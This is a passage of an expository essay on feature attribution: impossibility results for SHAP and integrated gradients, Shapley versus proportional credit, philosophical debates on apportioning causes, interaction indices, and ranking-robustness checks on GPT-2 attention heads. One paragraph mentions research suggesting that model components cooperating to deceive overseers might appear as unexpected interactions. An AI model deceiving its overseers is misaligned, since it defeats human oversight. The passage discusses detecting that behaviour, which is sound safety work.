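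The problem arises even in a model with one input. Suppose the input goes from 0 at the baseline to 1, and the output goes from 0 to 5. Efficiency requires the input's credit to be 5. The credit is the same whether the output is still rising at 1 or peaked at 0.8 and is now falling, so an applicant can't tell from it whether to raise or lower the input.

The general theorem treats this as a test between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling", with only the score as evidence. If the test has to work for every model in a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, its success rates on the two hypotheses can't sum to more than 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof shows that any score can occur with any behaviour near the input, because changing the model far from the input can move the score to any value.

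A guarantee for every model is a demanding standard, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the counterexamples, so Bilodeau and colleagues also measured average performance. In a simple family of curves with randomly chosen coefficients, the score had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on real data and tested how well different methods predicted whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

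These results don't favour one splitting rule over another. With one input, there is no interaction to divide, so a better split couldn't help. The problem comes from the value function, which compares the present input with a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model many times near the present input.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different limit, on rankings, in *The Attribution Impossibility*. If two features carry the same information, models trained with different random seeds may rely on different ones. A ranking that correctly describes each model then changes from one training run to the next, and a stable ranking has to report the two features as tied. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. The splitting rule stayed the same throughout, so the next training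 run could reverse a ranking even if an analyst has shown that it doesn't depend on the rule.

### The case for a proportional rule

Correlated inputs are also the basis of a recent argument against the Shapley value. Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, use the example

y = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001·x₃

All three inputs have the same variance. The first and third have a correlation of 0.9, and the second is independent of both. The outcome to divide is the variance of y, and the value of a group of inputs is the share of that variance it can predict.

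| Input | Coefficient | Shapley credit | Proportional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.298 | 0.500 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| x₃ | 0.001 | 0.203 | 0.0000005 |

The Shapley value gives a fifth of the credit to an input that barely affects y, and takes it from x₁, which has the same coefficient as x₂. Proportional shares look clearly better here, more because of the table of outcomes than because of the rule.

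A simpler case with two inputs shows why. Suppose the output is just x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Knowing x₁, with or without x₂, explains all the variance in the output, while knowing only x₂ explains 0.81 of it. The Shapley value then gives x₂ a credit of 0.405, and the proportional split gives it 0.448.

Cho and Joseph apply their proportional rule to a table of losses instead, which records how much variance becomes unexplained when a group is removed. Removing x₂ loses nothing, removing x₁ loses 0.19, and removing both loses everything. The proportional rule then gives x₂ no credit, while the Shapley value gives it 0.405 from either table. The advantage therefore comes from combining proportional shares with losses, and an analyst who adopted proportional shares without the table of losses would make the problem worse.

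Whether it is a mistake to credit a stand-in also depends on the question being asked. If the question is which inputs the formula uses, x₂ should get zero. But suppose a lending model uses postcodes and ignores race, and the two are strongly correlated. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination would want race to get some credit. An engineer who may lose access to x₁ would also want to know that x₂ can replace most of it.

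### Whether shares are facts

All of these arguments assume that there is a right division to find. The geneticist Richard Lewontin denies this in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). If two men each lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution to the wall. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. Lewontin thinks it equally absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

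In his 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) contrasts such cases with a particle pulled by both gravity and electricity. Physics has a separate law for each force, and the forces add up, so it makes sense to ask which contributed more to the acceleration. Genes and environment have no separate effects to compare, because a plant with no genes and a plant with no environment both have a height of zero.

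Lewontin also rejects the usual way around the problem, which is to divide the variation in a population instead of the height of one individual. The answer then depends on which genes and environments are common. It also can't be used to predict the results of an intervention, since putting every plant in the same environment can increase the variation in height if the genetic types differ more than usual in that environment. He recommends studying the table of outcomes for every combination of genes and environment, and giving up the "endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

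Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, replies that a cause's strength is meaningful once someone specifies the alternative it is compared with. In an invented example, a corn plant grown from an expensive strain with the best fertiliser reaches 145 cm. The genes made a difference of 145 cm compared with no genes, and the environment made the same difference compared with no environment. The fertiliser made a difference of 45 cm compared with the average of the other two fertiliser options, and the strain made a difference of 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two strains.

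In another version, a farmer can spend a fixed budget on better seed or better fertiliser. The farmer should buy fertiliser if seed would add 2.5 cm and fertiliser 7.5 cm, but seed if they would add 5 cm and 3 cm respectively. Both answers follow from facts about the field, and neither requires deciding which cause is more important in general.

This is a good reply to the claim that comparing interacting causes is meaningless, but it doesn't justify dividing credit into shares. Northcott's causal strengths are leave-one-out effects measured against a chosen baseline. The two effects of 145 cm don't add up to the plant's height, and he doesn't intend them to. Lewontin therefore seems right that no fact about the field determines which cause gets credit for the last 6 tonnes. A rule could still be right for a particular purpose. The bricklayer and the man who mixes the mortar both have to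 be paid, and some ways of dividing the money are better than others, even though no fact about the wall determines each worker's share.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

The leave-one-out effect is the relevant number for deciding whether to remove a cause. Suppose irrigation costs the equivalent of 5 tonnes. Giving it up would lose 7 tonnes, so the farmer should keep it. A farmer who relied on irrigation's Shapley credit of 4 tonnes would cancel it, because the credit is less than the cost, and end up 2 tonnes worse off. Deciding whether to remove several causes requires the effect of removing them all together, which no sum of individual credits reliably gives.

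Payment does require efficiency. If one company owns the fertiliser and another the irrigation, any division that gives the first at least 3 tonnes and the second at least 1 leaves neither worse off than working alone. Within those limits, they can agree to split the surplus equally, in proportion to what each invested, or in some other way. The same applies to damages. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility between two risk factors after the harm has occurred. A court may need such a rule, and can reasonably prefer one that is simple and known in advance, without supposing that it uncovers a hidden fact.

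Efficiency is often a drawback when setting incentives. As the section on cooperating agents explained, it can force an agent's blame to rise after the agent improves, so a developer training agents has good reason to drop the efficiency requirement.

For prediction, the best number depends on what the analyst wants to predict. Suppose they want one number per cause that comes as close as possible to the whole table, counting every combination equally. The Banzhaf value gives the best fit by least squares. For the field, that means estimating the harvest as

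−1.5 + 6 (if fertiliser is present) + 4 (if irrigation is present)

This formula is wrong by 1.5 tonnes for all four combinations. Reporting the interaction of 6 as a third number removes the error completely.

### Reporting interactions undivided

Since the interactions have a better claim to uniqueness than the shares do, an analyst could report them and stop there. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris take this approach in a method they developed mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They write a function as its average, plus a contribution from each input, plus an interaction for each pair, and so on for larger groups. An absent input gets random values from a distribution that the analyst chooses. For the product of two inputs x and y, the interaction is

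(x − average of x) × (y − average of y) − covariance of x and y

The formula measures how far the two inputs depart from their averages together, beyond what is normal for the data.

They are interested in oversight. If a model behaves differently after deployment, a slightly higher score for one component may mean little, but an interaction that never appeared in testing would be a qualitative change. They suggest that parts of a model cooperating to deceive its overseers might show up as an unexpected interaction.

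Even when interactions are left undivided, their values depend on the choice of table. In the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, two ways of handling absent inputs gave interactions of 2 and −1.5, while MacLeod and colleagues' formula gives 1.5.

The computation required is a more serious obstacle. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups in all. As a quick check, MacLeod and colleagues suggest removing a set of components together and comparing the effect with the sum of their individual effects. A difference proves that the components interact, although it doesn't identify which ones. If there is no difference, the components may still interact, because positive and negative interactions may have cancelled out.

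Most analysts therefore stop at pairs and must decide how to assign the larger interactions. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) proposes an index that reports exact interactions for all groups below a chosen size and splits each larger interaction equally among the groups of that size within it. The paper proves that this is the only index that satisfies versions of the four Shapley axioms and a fifth axiom, which forbids assigning a larger interaction to groups below the chosen size. The older Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency. The safe with three keys and 12 coins illustrates the difference between the two indices.

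| Report | Each key | Each pair of keys | All three keys | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided interactions | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 4 | not reported | not reported | 12 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, up to pairs | 0 | 4 | not reported | 12 |
| Shapley interaction index, up to pairs | 4 | 6 | not reported | 30 |

No two keys open the safe, but someone who saw the Shapley-Taylor scores would naturally conclude that any two work well together. The index again splits credit equally, this time among pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the largest groups scored absorb higher-order interactions, and say that raising the limit on group size reduces the distortion but makes the explanation longer. Other indices use other conventions. Faith-Shap, for example, uses the scores that best fit the whole table.

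Even the undivided list depends on whether we measure the effects of adding heads or removing them. Suppose any one of three identical heads is enough to produce a behaviour worth 1. If we start with no heads and add them, the list has three separate effects of 1, three pairwise interactions of −1 and a three-way interaction of 1. If we start with all three and measure the damage from removing them, the only nonzero entry is a three-way interaction of 1. Both lists describe the same table, but the shorter one makes it much easier to see that a safety team has to remove all three heads to stop the behaviour.

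### Testing whether a ranking depends on the rule

An analyst who still wants to rank causes can check whether the choice of rule matters. Let each interaction go to its members in any proportions, as long as no share is negative, and find the lowest and highest credit that each cause can get:

lowest credit = separate effect + all negative interactions that include the cause

highest credit = separate effect + all positive interactions that include the cause

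In the field, fertiliser's credit ranges from 3 to 9 tonnes and irrigation's from 1 to 7. Because the ranges overlap, the data alone don't determine which ranks first. All six rules rank fertiliser first, but giving the whole interaction to irrigation would put irrigation ahead, 7 to 3, so agreement among popular rules doesn't prove that the order is fixed. If fertiliser alone had added 8 tonnes, irrigation alone 1 and the two together 12, the ranges would be 8 to 11 and 1 to 4, and fertiliser would rank first under any division within those ranges.

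With two causes, each cause's range runs between its first-in effect and its leave-one-out effect. The range can be wider than seems reasonable when there are more causes. For example, each of the three identical heads has a range from −1 to 2, although adding a head never changes the outcome by less than 0 or more than 1. A stricter version of the test sets the range from the smallest to the largest change a cause makes across all orders of adding causes, which is 0 to 1 here. This range includes the Shapley value and every other average over orders, but it may exclude some proportional splits.

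Calculating either version exactly requires the whole table. A partial check needs far fewer outcomes because it uses only each cause's first-in and leave-one-out effects, which both lie within its full range. For GPT-2's 144 heads, measuring both effects takes 290 outcomes: one for each head alone, one for each head removed, one with all heads, and one with none. If the intervals between these effects overlap, the ranking depends on the rule. If they don't overlap, the ranking may still depend on the rule, because a head's effect when only some of the other heads are present could fall outside its interval.

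The six heads compared in the section on GPT-2 fail this check because all their intervals overlap. Head 9.9, the strongest name mover, has effects of 0.29 and 2.58, and head 10.10, a backup, has effects of 0.11 and 0.48, so even their order depends on how the analyst divides their interactions. An analyst who finds a pair whose intervals don't overlap should repeat the measurement with other baselines and, where possible, with retrained models, because the check doesn't account for how either would change the table.
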